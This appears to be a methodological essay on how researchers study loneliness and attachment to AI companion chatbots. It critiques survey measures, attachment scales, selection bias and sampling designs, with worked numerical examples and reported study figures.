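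The figure of 92.9% is high partly because donors needed only one conversation about companionship to be counted. They gave about 20 conversations each on average. If one conversation in eight were about companionship, and these were spread at random, 93% of people with 20 conversations would have at least one. The actual rates were much higher, with emotional and social support appearing in 80.3% of the donated conversations and romantic role-play in 68.0%. But some of this was fiction. In one conversation filed under emotional support, the user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds like a fantasy novel.

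The paper also reports that 47.8% of people who had not picked companionship as their main use had at least one companionship conversation. This is hard to reconcile with the 92.9% figure for all donors. People who picked companionship were no more likely than others to donate, so they should make up about 12% of donors. Even if all of them had a companionship conversation, the share of all donors who did would be at most about 54%. For both figures to be right, at least 86% of donors would have to have picked companionship. One of the figures may count something other than people. Until the researchers explain the difference, it is safer to say only that companionship talk was common among donors.

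### Does a small social network matter?

Zhang and colleagues also asked users how many relatives and friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. These questions measure isolation, not loneliness. They then estimated how the size of this close network related to each measure of companionship, adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and time on the app.

| Measure of companionship | People with data | Link with network size | 95% confidence interval |
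|---|---|---|---|
| Picked it as main use | 1,131 | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Used companionship words | 1,131 | −0.03 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Share of donated conversations | 237 | 0.00 | −0.12 to 0.12 |

In each of the top two rows, a user whose network score was one standard deviation lower was about three percentage points more likely to count as a companionship user. Only the top row's result is statistically significant, but the second row's estimate is just less precise. Answers vary more when half the sample says yes than when an eighth does, so the same number of people gives a wider interval. The table therefore doesn't show that isolated people say they want companionship but don't describe their chatbots as companions. To claim that network size matters more for one measure than for the other, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two estimates, which here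 is about zero.

However, a rise of three percentage points is proportionally larger from 11.8% than from 51.0%. Among 1,000 users, the number of companionship users would go from 118 to 148 in the first case, a rise of about a quarter, and from 510 to 540 in the second, a rise of about 6%. A charity estimating how many more isolated people it might have to help would care about the number of extra users, which is 30 in both cases. The proportional rise is more informative for someone asking what sets companionship users apart, and it makes the top row better evidence for the compensation view. Even in that row, network size and all the other characteristics together accounted for only 3.2% of the variation.

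The estimate of zero in the bottom row doesn't contradict the others. Its interval includes −0.03 and effects four times as large in either direction. It is also for a different variable, the share of a person's conversations that were about companionship.

Another problem with donated chats is that people choose whether to give them. Zhang and colleagues paid $20 for a donation, and donors could remove sensitive passages and decide which conversations to share. Donors had used the app for longer, disclosed more to chatbots and had lower well-being than other users. They also used chatbots more intensively according to the supplement's text, but less intensively according to its table. To correct for these differences, the team used a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. But the published equation for donation includes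 only time on the app, gender, age and relationship status. It leaves out disclosure, intensity and well-being, all of which predicted who donated.

The answer also depends on which measure of involvement a study uses. Users with smaller networks disclosed more to chatbots (−0.10) but did not use them more intensively (0.01). Greenwood and Shang found that loneliness was unrelated to how often people used chatbots or how comforting they found them, but lonelier people were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans.

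### Single people and non-binary users

Zhang and colleagues found that single users were about five percentage points less likely than others to pick companionship as their main use of chatbots (interval −0.08 to −0.01). They also used chatbots less intensively. The compensation view would lead one to expect more companionship use among single people. Single users also had lower well-being, so they were not avoiding companions because they were happier.

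Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between being single and having a small network (−0.11), and suggest that many single people have enough support from friends and family. This is plausible, but the analysis already allowed for network size. The option's wording may also have mattered, since people with partners have an extra reason to use a chatbot to improve a relationship. The result is modest and one of many the team tested, and it needs repeating with a better question.

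The results for non-binary users depend even more on the measure. On the forced-choice question, they were 18 percentage points more likely than women to pick companionship as their main use. But they were only 3 points more likely to use companionship keywords when describing their chatbots, a difference well within the margin of error. They also used chatbots less intensively. All these estimates are rough because there were fewer than 60 non-binary users.

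### A result that holds across measures

Companionship use was associated with lower well-being on all three measures, once the researchers controlled for how intensively people used chatbots. The coefficients were −0.48 for main use, −0.32 for keywords and −0.27 for the share of donated conversations. Since the measures have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the association more believable, though it doesn't show that chatbots caused the lower well-being.

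Zhang and colleagues also report that the association was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot to them, but this depends on how companionship use was measured. The coefficient for the extra effect of intensity was −0.31 for main use and 0.01 for keywords. For disclosure, it was −0.38 for main use and a non-significant −0.11 for keywords. The claim that heavy, confiding companionship users are worst off therefore rests on the 11.8% who chose companionship as their main use.

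### Testing for an attachment bond

None of the three measures distinguishes companionship use from attachment. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues found this problem to be common when they reviewed 12 studies of people's ties to robots and chatbots. They concluded in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

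This is a judgement on the evidence, and users may well be attached even though no study in the review established it. The 12 studies were also not exhaustive. The records of the original database search had been lost, so the team went back and checked each source, dropping two and adding one. The studies ranged from care robots to scripted chatbots, which may have little in common with recent companions.

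Researchers could measure attachment better by testing each of its four functions separately. The questions in this table come from or resemble those in WHOTO ("Who To Turn To"), a questionnaire about human attachment figures. The observations it lists are suggestions.

| Function | Question | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close | Who do you most like to spend time with? | Does the user open the app with no task in mind? |
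| Safe haven | Who do you want to be with when you are upset? | Who does the user contact first after a bad day? |
| Secure base | Who can you always count on? | Does talking to the companion make a user more willing to try something hard than talking to an unfamiliar chatbot does? |
| Distress at separation | Who do you dislike being away from? | Is the user more upset by losing the companion than by losing an equally useful tool? |

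Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, adapted WHOTO for AI and gave it to 56 people in China with an average age of 24. They asked two questions about each of three functions and counted a function as present if someone said yes to either. By this count, they report that 52% sought to stay close to AI, 77% used it as a safe haven and 75% used it as a secure base.

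The individual answers are much less striking. Forty-two people counted on AI for advice, but only 11 wanted to be with it when they were upset. The 77% with a "safe haven" is 43 people, and all but one of them qualified by asking for advice, which people might also seek from a source they aren't attached to. The figure for the secure base can't be right, because nine people would want to tell AI first about an achievement and 22 felt they could always count on it. Even if no one said yes to both, that is at most 31 of the 56, or 55%. The summary from Waseda University, where the researchers work, highlighted the 75% who turned to AI for advice.

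Adapting the questions also made it easier to answer yes. In the original WHOTO, people name the person they turn to, so they have to choose among everyone in their life. In Yang and Oshio's table, the question is whether AI is "included among" those people. Tomas could say yes even if he would go to his wife first.

Their version has no questions specifically about separation. Liwski's *College Students' Television Friends* adapted WHOTO to favourite television characters and covered all four functions. Among 226 students, those with stronger parasocial relationships scored higher on the questions about each function. They were also lonelier, but loneliness was no longer significantly related to the bond after Liwski controlled for attachment anxiety and avoidance. This gives some support to the disposition view, using a measure of the bond that was closer to attachment theory than most.

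### Grief after an update

Separation is hard to study ethically because researchers can't easily take away a companion that someone depends on, but companies sometimes do so when they update their products. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes how De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such updates. In the first, in February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In the second, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than its predecessor.

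The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope" appeared in about 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that did.

Negative posts alone would be weak evidence of attachment, because people also complain when a company removes something they have paid for. Posts about losing a particular companion are better evidence, since they suggest that a working replacement was not good enough. But they are evidence of only one of the four functions of attachment.

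De Freitas attributes the larger change on the Replika forum to the app's focus on intimacy. But the updates also differed in that OpenAI had announced its change in advance and Replika had removed a whole kind of conversation. The analysis compares posts, so different people may have been writing before and after each update. It also cannot count users who noticed the update and felt nothing, as Edith might.

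Researchers can interview the same people over time to learn how a change affects them. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of the loss of AI companions, includes a Norwegian study in which 25 Replika users were interviewed this way. According to the review, updates and glitches damaged users' trust and their sense of who the companion was, and led to grief and the end of the relationship. A usage log would record only that these people had stopped using the app, as it would for someone who got bored.

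### Problems with asking users

Most of what researchers know about attachment to AI comes from users' own answers, which can mislead in several ways.

Stigma can make loneliness and attachment look related when they aren't. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 users are lonely and 20% are attached, and that neither makes the other more likely. Half of the users answer honestly, and the other half are too embarrassed to admit to either. In a survey, 200 people will say they are lonely, and 40 of them (20%) will say they are attached. Among the 800 who say they are not lonely, only 60 (7.5%) will say they are attached. Lonely people would seem nearly three times as likely to be attached, only because some users are more candid than others. Stigma can also affect measures of use. One of the seven questions about intensity in the Character.AI survey was whether users were proud to tell people they used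 character chatbots, so an embarrassed user would score lower than a proud one who used them just as much.

Recall is unreliable too. Zhang and colleagues asked users to estimate how long they had spent on Character.AI each day over the past week. Random errors make real correlations look weaker, but errors can also depend on mood. Someone who feels lonely today may remember the week as lonelier than it was, and may also remember relying on a companion more than they did. Researchers could check the reported hours against complete logs, but they would still have to rely on users' memories of how they felt.

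When a survey lets users choose only one reason for using a companion, researchers learn only their main reason. Suppose Tomas, who has friends, and a man who has none both use a companion for company, but Tomas enjoys the storytelling slightly more. Only the other man would count as a companionship user. Because people with friends tend to have a different main reason, the answers would show a link between companionship use and isolation. Letting users select several reasons and rate the importance of each would avoid this.

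Single questions about loneliness are convenient but imprecise. The Character.AI survey included only one, and Zhang and colleagues averaged it with five others, on topics such as life satisfaction and belonging, to get a well-being score. In a Stanford news story (2026), Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The well-being score can't support a claim that specific, because it could fall without anyone becoming lonelier.

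Imprecision also shrinks correlations. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the true correlation between loneliness and attachment were 0.20, and the measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, a study would find about 0.12 on average. Longer scales reduce this problem. The revised UCLA Loneliness Scale, which Liwski used, has 20 statements about experiences such as lacking companionship. But it combines social and emotional loneliness in one score, so a researcher who wants to know which matters needs separate questions. The choice of measure can also affect conclusions about change. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness on one measure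 but not on another.

Scales designed for human relationships can measure something different when the partner is a machine. Questionnaires on attachment anxiety measure, among other things, whether people fear that a partner will leave. A user who doesn't fear this may be secure, or may just know that a chatbot cannot choose to leave. Similarly, Ciriello and colleagues measured intimacy partly with the statement "My AI companion cares deeply for me", but agreement also depends on whether the user thinks a machine can care. People who attribute minds to machines will score higher on this item even if their bond is no stronger.

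According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers measure dependence on chatbots either by adapting scales for internet, smartphone or social media addiction or by writing their own, and they may confuse emotional dependence with relying on AI to get things done. A measure based on a theory of love, like the one used in a study covered by *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, could easily pick out different people than a measure based on addiction. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* says that a high dependence score is not in itself a sign of addiction or harm.

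### Scales made for bonds with AI

Several teams have written scales specifically for attachment to AI. Yang and Oshio tested their seven-statement scale on 242 people in China. Four statements measure attachment anxiety towards AI (for example, "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection"), and three measure avoidance (for example, "I prefer not to be too close to AI").

The scale measures how people handle closeness to AI, not whether they have a bond with it. Someone who never thinks about ChatGPT after closing it would score low on anxiety, and so would someone securely attached to a companion. Yang and Oshio expected anxiety towards AI to correlate with how often people used it, but it didn't (−0.03). Anxiety towards AI was only weakly correlated with anxiety towards people (0.17), and avoidance of AI had no correlation with avoidance of people (0.00). Both results weaken the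 case for the disposition view. But the average score for anxiety towards AI was only 2.26 out of 7, which means few of these people can have cared much whether AI returned their feelings.

Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, developed a different scale with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, the scale's 15 statements cover emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral consideration. People with higher scores tended to be lonelier, more socially anxious and more anxiously attached to people. Kasturiratna and Hartanto also found that these people were more satisfied with their lives.

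This scale measures the strength of a tie, so it is more useful for finding out who is attached. But its definition of attachment includes using AI in place of human contact, which is part of the compensation view. Lonely people have less human contact and are more likely to use AI this way, so the total score will correlate with loneliness even if lonely people feel no closer to AI than others do. To test the compensation view fairly, researchers should use only the questions on emotional closeness. Moral consideration is also separate from attachment, since a person might think it wrong to insult any chatbot without being fond of one.

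Chen, Ren and colleagues separately measure how people use AI, how unique they find their interactions with it, and what qualities they see in the relationship. Researchers can therefore test whether use predicts how people see the relationship, as the exposure view implies. However, someone can find these interactions unique without finding any one companion irreplaceable.

### Whether a score means the same thing for everyone

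A scale can work well in one group and still give misleading comparisons between groups. Suppose researchers ask Replika and ChatGPT users how strongly they agree that they would be upset if their chatbot were unavailable. A ChatGPT user with a deadline tomorrow might agree strongly because they need the chatbot for work, even if they aren't attached to it.

Statisticians describe an answer to such a question with a simple equation:

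answer = starting point + slope × strength of bond + error

The starting point is the average answer from people with no bond, and the slope is how much that average rises with each one-point increase in the bond. Suppose the slope is 1 in both groups, but the starting point is 1 for Replika users and 3 for ChatGPT users. Replika users with a bond of 2 would then have the same average answer, 3, as ChatGPT users with no bond.

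Different slopes distort comparisons of how strongly loneliness affects attachment. If the slope were 1 for Replika users and 0.5 for ChatGPT users, loneliness would appear to have half as much effect among ChatGPT users, even if it strengthened the bond equally in both groups.

A scale has measurement invariance when its questions measure attachment in the same way in each group. Researchers can compare how strongly loneliness relates to attachment in two groups if each question has the same slope in both, meaning that answers change by the same amount as attachment rises. To compare the groups' average attachment, they also need each question to have the same starting point, which is the answer expected at a fixed baseline level of attachment. They check this by fitting one model that lets the slopes and starting points differ between groups and another that forces them to be equal. If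 the second model fits the data much worse, at least one question works differently between groups, and researchers can try to identify it, then drop it or adjust the model to allow for the difference.

Some of the best evidence on dispositions depends on questions working the same way in different groups. Ciriello and colleagues found that loneliness related to intimacy differently in secure and insecure users, which assumes that a given increase in intimacy raised scores on the intimacy questions by the same amount in both groups. Avoidant people might be reluctant to agree that a companion "cares deeply" for them, however close they feel. Yang and Oshio did not report a test of invariance for their scale, so it can't yet support comparisons between groups such as Chinese and American users. Studies that follow people over time have the same problem, because a statement about missing a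 companion may mean something different after a year than it did after a week.

### A minimum set of measures

A study of who becomes attached should combine scales, logs and interviews. The scales should measure each of the four functions of attachment for one named companion, and whether the user would accept a replacement. Users should answer the same questions about a close friend and about a useful tool such as a search engine. Someone who would be equally upset to lose the companion or the search engine is probably not attached to either.

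Researchers should measure loneliness with several questions and score emotional and social loneliness separately. Isolation needs its own measure, such as the number of people someone could confide in. Questions about companionship use and harm should be separate from these measures. To compare groups, researchers should test for measurement invariance, which means checking that the questions measure the same thing in each group. They should publish the result for each measure, including those that show no relationship.

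Logs can show when people used a companion and for how long, without relying on their memory. If users agree to share the times of all their conversations, researchers don't need to read private messages or let users choose which ones to share. But researchers can learn little from logs about what the conversations meant. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or someone's main way of coping.

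Interviews can fill that gap, and they are most useful with people whose scale scores don't match their usage logs, such as someone who uses a companion for three hours a day but scores low on every function of attachment. An interviewer can ask whether the person saw a romance with the companion as a story or a relationship, and what they did the last time the service was down.

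## Who is in the sample

Even with good scales, logs and interviews, researchers can't find out who becomes attached by studying only people who use AI companions now. They also need people who never tried one, to tell whether loneliness makes someone more likely to start, and people who quit, to tell how often trying one leads to a bond.

When Zhang and colleagues reached 439 Character.AI users again after about a year, 108 of them, about a quarter, had stopped using the app. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed (odds ratio 1.95, where 1 means no difference). Those who had used it mainly for companionship were about as likely to stay as other users (1.03), and non-binary users had only about a third of the odds of staying that women had. A sample of current users will therefore overrepresent heavy users relative to everyone who has tried the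 app, but not necessarily people who wanted company.

Long-term users can make up most of a survey's sample even when few of the people who start using an app stay. Suppose 100 people start using an app each month. Ninety quit after a month, and ten stay for 20 months. Two years later, the app has about 290 users at any one time, and 200 of them (69%) are long-term users, although only 10% of the people who start become long-term users. The survey of student Replika users accepted only people with more than a month on the app, so it would have missed the 90% who quit.

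### How loneliness can look protective

A survey of users can even show an effect in the wrong direction. Imagine 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 are lonely and 2,000 enjoy role-play. The traits are unrelated, so 400 people have both. Of the people with at least one trait, 20% start using an AI companion, compared with 1.25% of people with neither. Regardless of loneliness, 50% of users who enjoy role-play become attached, compared with 10% of other users.

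| | People | Users | Attached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, enjoy role-play | 400 | 80 | 40 |
| Lonely, don't enjoy role-play | 1,600 | 320 | 32 |
| Not lonely, enjoy role-play | 1,600 | 320 | 160 |
| Not lonely, don't enjoy role-play | 6,400 | 80 | 8 |
| **All lonely people** | 2,000 | 400 | 72 |
| **Everyone else** | 8,000 | 400 | 168 |

Two researchers can both count correctly and reach opposite conclusions about loneliness. One who surveys only the 800 users will find that 18% of the lonely ones are attached (72 of 400), compared with 42% of the others (168 of 400), so loneliness seems to protect people from attachment. One who surveys all 10,000 people will find that 3.6% of the lonely are attached, compared with 2.1% of everyone else, so loneliness looks like a risk factor.

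The results differ because people who like role-play are five times as likely to become attached, and only 20% of lonely users like it, compared with 80% of other users. Lonely people have a reason to join whether or not they like role-play, while others join mostly because they enjoy it. Loneliness and a taste for role-play are therefore strongly related among the 800 users, though they are unrelated among the 10,000 people. Statisticians call this collider bias, a form of selection bias that can arise when two traits both affect who gets into the sample.

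In this example, loneliness makes people four times as likely to start using a companion (20% against 5%), but has no effect on whether users become attached. A researcher who compared lonely users with other users who had the same taste for role-play would find them equally likely to become attached.

The fact that most attached users aren't lonely is weak evidence against the compensation view. In the example, 70% of attached users aren't lonely because most people aren't, yet lonely people are still 1.7 times as likely as others to become attached.

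Collider bias depends on how the two traits combine to affect who joins, so it doesn't always appear. Suppose instead that 5% of people with neither trait join, 10% of people with one trait do, and 20% of people with both do. A third of lonely users and a third of other users would then enjoy role-play, and 23% of each group would be attached. Loneliness would no longer look protective in the survey of users. Researchers therefore can't assume that selection explains a surprising result, but they can check whether it does. If it does, lonely users should be less interested than other users in whatever else draws people to the product.

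Selection might explain why some findings seem to conflict. Silicon Canals describes a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, in which people with larger social networks were more strongly attached to chatbots, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But several studies that include non-users have found that people who talk to chatbots about personal matters are lonelier than people who don't. If the result about networks comes mainly from people who already used chatbots, both findings could be true, since sociable people who take up a chatbot may be unusually keen on it. However, a small network is not the same as loneliness, and sociable people may just bond more readily, as the extension view holds. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how the size of people's networks affected whether they started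 using chatbots.

### Fan communities and paid panels

Attached users are easiest to find in an online community for fans of a companion app, where Ciriello and colleagues recruited most of their 277 users. Tomas could have seen a recruitment post when he searched the forums after the update, but Edith has no reason to visit them. Researchers can use these samples to learn what strong bonds are like and to compare members with one another, but not to estimate how common attachment is, because attachment is one of the reasons people join. If half of the attached users in the example above joined a forum, along with a tenth of the unattached ones, 68% of the forum's members would be attached, compared with 30% of all users and 2.4% of the whole population.

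Commercial survey panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires for small rewards, reach a wider range of people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) used a panel run by the polling firm YouGov. In May 2026, YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet and selected 4,031 of them to match the adult population on gender, age, race and education. Of these, 1,000 (27% after weighting) had recently used AI for social or emotional purposes and answered the full questionnaire.

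This design can estimate how common such use is in different groups. For example, 30% of men and 24% of women qualified. But the 3,031 people who didn't qualify answered only the screening questions, so the survey can't show whether users are lonelier than non-users. Asking everyone two or three questions about loneliness before the screening would have made that comparison possible.

Self-selection is a harder problem. People who choose to join an online panel may be lonelier than others of the same age and education, or more comfortable confiding in a computer. Matching and weighting can't correct for these differences unless researchers have measured them.

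### Surveys in schools

Researchers can reach most young people in an area through schools, including those who have never talked to a chatbot. *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey by Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt of 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools. At first, 234 students (14.6%) seemed to have had a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month. But when the researchers read the students' own descriptions, they found that most of these conversations were practical. Only 39 students (2.4%) had used a chatbot for social conversation or emotional support.

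Those 39 were lonelier and felt less supported than both students who didn't use chatbots and students who used them only for practical tasks. They also tended to start these conversations when they felt lonely or were in a bad mood. This supports the compensation view's account of who starts using chatbots for company.

The study offers much less evidence about attachment. A sense of friendship with the chatbot did not significantly predict use, and 39 people are too few to divide further. If one in five of them were attached, there would be only about eight to compare with everyone else. Herbener warns that students interested in chatbots may have been more likely to take part. That would inflate the 2.4%, but it wouldn't by itself make the social users look lonelier.

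A much larger school study found a similar pattern. Kamilla Bonnesen, Tracy Vaillancourt and their colleagues surveyed 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 between May 2025 and March 2026, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. By the study's criteria, 57.7% of these students had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. Students who had asked a chatbot also felt lonelier and less sure that they mattered to other people.

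The study also includes students who hadn't used AI in this way, so we can work out who was more likely to do so. Roughly 35% of students with serious emotional problems had turned to a chatbot, about two and a half times the rate among students without such problems (14%). Emotional problems were still 26% more common among the students who had turned to AI after the researchers accounted for demographics, loneliness, feeling that one matters to others, and use of AI for schoolwork. But asking for advice about a quarrel is very different from being attached to a chatbot, and a survey at one point in time can't show whether the emotional problems or the chatbot use came first.

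### Probability samples

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so researchers can calculate how far off the results might be because of random selection. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. Pew now recruits its survey panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses and inviting the adult at each address who has the next birthday.

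Pew selects people at random, but they can refuse to take part. About 12% of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited to the panel agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active by February 2026, and 87% of the members selected for this survey completed it. Multiplying these figures gives an overall response rate of 3%. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the people who refuse resemble those who take part. Pew weights its results to match the population on characteristics such as age, education, religion, internet use and volunteering, but not on loneliness. If lonely people are more likely to refuse than others with the same characteristics, the weighted results will still underrepresent them.

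Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), found that 72% had tried an AI companion. Of the 1,060 participants, 719 came from a probability panel and 341 from a commercial one. The pollsters adjusted the commercial panel's interviews to reduce bias. Participants could count ChatGPT if they used it as a companion, and Robb and Mann accept that some may have counted homework help too.

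The figures were lower for narrower questions. A third of the teenagers used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, including 18% who practised conversation or social skills. 9% used or saw one as a friend or best friend. The most common reasons for use were entertainment (30% of users) and curiosity (28%), while 6% said that a companion helped them feel less lonely. 80% of users spent more time with friends than with AI companions.

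These answers suggest that most teenagers don't turn to AI companions mainly because they are lonely. But users could choose at most three reasons, and a lonely teenager might also use a companion because it is fun. The survey had no loneliness scale, so Robb and Mann couldn't test whether users were lonelier than the 28% who had never tried a companion.

### Age, partners and loneliness

Young American adults are much more likely than older ones to use chatbots for company. The table combines Gottfried and colleagues' figures on overall use with the breakdown by purpose in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

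| Share of American adults who use chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| For emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| For companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Much of the age difference in companionship use arises because younger adults are more likely to use chatbots at all. Adults under 30 are about seven times as likely as those over 64 to use one for companionship. Among chatbot users, the rates are roughly 11% and 4%, so the younger group is only two or three times as likely to do so. This comparison is rough because the survey included 1,290 people aged 65 and over, and the 1% who use chatbots for companionship amount to about 13 people. Learning much about users of Edith's age would require a far larger survey.

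These figures don't contradict the finding by Ciriello and colleagues that older users feel more intimacy with their companions. Few older people use a chatbot for company, so attachment could still be rarer among older people as a whole, even if the older people who use one form stronger bonds on average.

Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, 15% of whom regularly talked to an AI romantic companion. The survey included no single people, so it can't show whether having a partner makes this more or less likely. The rate among people with partners would be half that of single people if 30% of single people did the same, but three times as high if only 5% did.

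The evidence on adults' loneliness agrees with the school studies. André Hajek, Hans-Helmut König and their colleagues surveyed nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74 (reported in Bükow, 2025, *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*). Those who used AI for personal conversation at least once a week were markedly lonelier and more isolated than those who never did, even after the researchers adjusted for many other characteristics. People who used it less often were somewhat worse off than those who never did. The differences were largest among men and younger people. The survey was online, so it would have missed isolated people who don't use the internet.

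All three studies that compared loneliness in users and non-users found that people who use chatbots socially are lonelier. These comparisons are better evidence for the compensation view than any survey of existing users, but they show who uses chatbots for company, not who forms a bond with them.

### How many people are attached

None of these national surveys tested for an attachment bond, and their questions about related experiences produced very different figures. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives the totals for its February survey. The polling firm Verasight asked one sample of 1,000 American adults about emotional connections (*Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*) and another 1,000 about companion apps (*Few Americans have used AI companion apps*). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions*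 (2026) includes the YouGov survey's screening questions.

| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | Ever feeling an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6.4% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | Using AI for at least one of seven social or personal purposes in the past six months (internet users only) | 27% |
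| Verasight, May 2026 | Ever using "AI companion apps" | 35% |

The 27% is high mainly because one of the seven purposes was amusement or entertainment, and 66% of the people who qualified had used AI for that. Someone who had only asked ChatGPT for jokes would count as a companion user. Only 20% of those who qualified had used AI for companionship when they felt lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's figure for companionship. Of those who qualified, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. They make up about 6% of adult internet users, which is close to Verasight's figure for emotional connection, although the two questions measure different things.

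Verasight's 35% is harder to explain. Gottfried and colleagues found that at most about one in ten adults used Character.AI, so some of Verasight's respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app. Estimates of AI romance vary even more. Gizmodo compares a survey in which 33% of Generation Z reported romantic interactions with AI with another in which 1% of adults under 40 said they had an AI companion. Someone who had flirted with an AI once would count in the first survey but probably not in the second.

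Careless answers are a particular problem when the outcome is rare. If 200 of 10,000 people are attached, and 2% of the other 9,800 tick the wrong box, the survey will count 396 attached people, almost half of whom aren't attached. People who tick boxes at random may also say that they are lonely when they aren't, which could create a false link in the data between loneliness and attachment.

### Surveying in two stages

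Researchers can survey people in two stages to study a rare outcome and still compare those who have it with everyone else. They first give a large probability sample a short questionnaire about loneliness, isolation, relevant traits, and past and present chatbot use, with a few questions about attachment. They then give long interviews to everyone who seems attached and to a random fraction of the others. Gottfried and colleagues used a similar method to study Asian Americans. They invited every Asian member of their panel, then gave these members' answers less weight so that the group counted in proportion to its share of the population.

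Researchers could screen the 10,000 people in the earlier example, then interview all of the attached users, half of the other users and one in 20 non-users.

| | Screened | Interviewed | Lonely people among those interviewed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users | 240 | 240 | 72 | 1 |
| Other users | 560 | 280 | 164 | 2 |
| Non-users | 9,200 | 460 | 80 | 20 |

The 980 interviews need to be weighted because each non-user interviewed represents 20 people and each unattached user represents two. Attached people make up 23% of the lonely interviewees (72 of 316) and 25% of the others (168 of 664), so without weights, loneliness would seem to make little difference. Weighting gives the correct rates of 3.6% for lonely people and 2.1% for others.

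Large weights magnify screening mistakes. If someone screened as a non-user turns out in the interview to be attached to ChatGPT, that one person will count as 20 attached people. The screening should therefore name the popular general-purpose chatbots and ask what people do with them, since many users wouldn't describe ChatGPT as a companion. In the YouGov survey, 83% of the people who qualified had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. A study that recruited only from companion apps would miss most of these people.

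The right comparison group depends on the question. To learn who starts using a companion, researchers should compare users with people who never tried one. To learn who becomes attached after starting, they need everyone who started, including people who left, so the second stage should include former users as a separate group. To learn who is harmed, they should compare attached users who were harmed with attached users who were not.

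### How large the sample must be

The first stage has to be large because few people are attached. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.6% and 2.1% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of lonely people they need is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ k] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of attachment among lonely people (0.036), p₂ is the rate among everyone else (0.021), and k is the number of other people for each lonely person (4). The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would need about 1,390 lonely people and 5,560 others, or nearly 7,000 in all, of whom about 170 would be attached.

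Weighting makes estimates less precise, which further raises the number of people to screen. The survey by Gottfried and colleagues has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for a simple random sample of the same size. Its 5,119 participants gave as much precision as a simple random sample of about 3,750. With a similar loss of precision, the study of attachment would need to screen about 9,500 people. If the true difference were half as large, it would need to screen about 23,000 even without that loss.

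By contrast, a study of current users would need only a little over 100 people to detect the difference between 18% and 42%, which helps explain why surveys of users are so appealing. Surveying more users would make the estimate more precise, but the difference would still be misleading.

### People whom adult surveys miss

Pew's survey excludes everyone under 18, although 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). Even a minimum age of 13 would be too high, because Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI of some kind. Recruiting through companion apps doesn't solve the problem, because some apps labelled adults-only check age only by asking users, as Robb and Mann point out. A 15-year-old who lied to get an account may appear in a survey of users as an adult.

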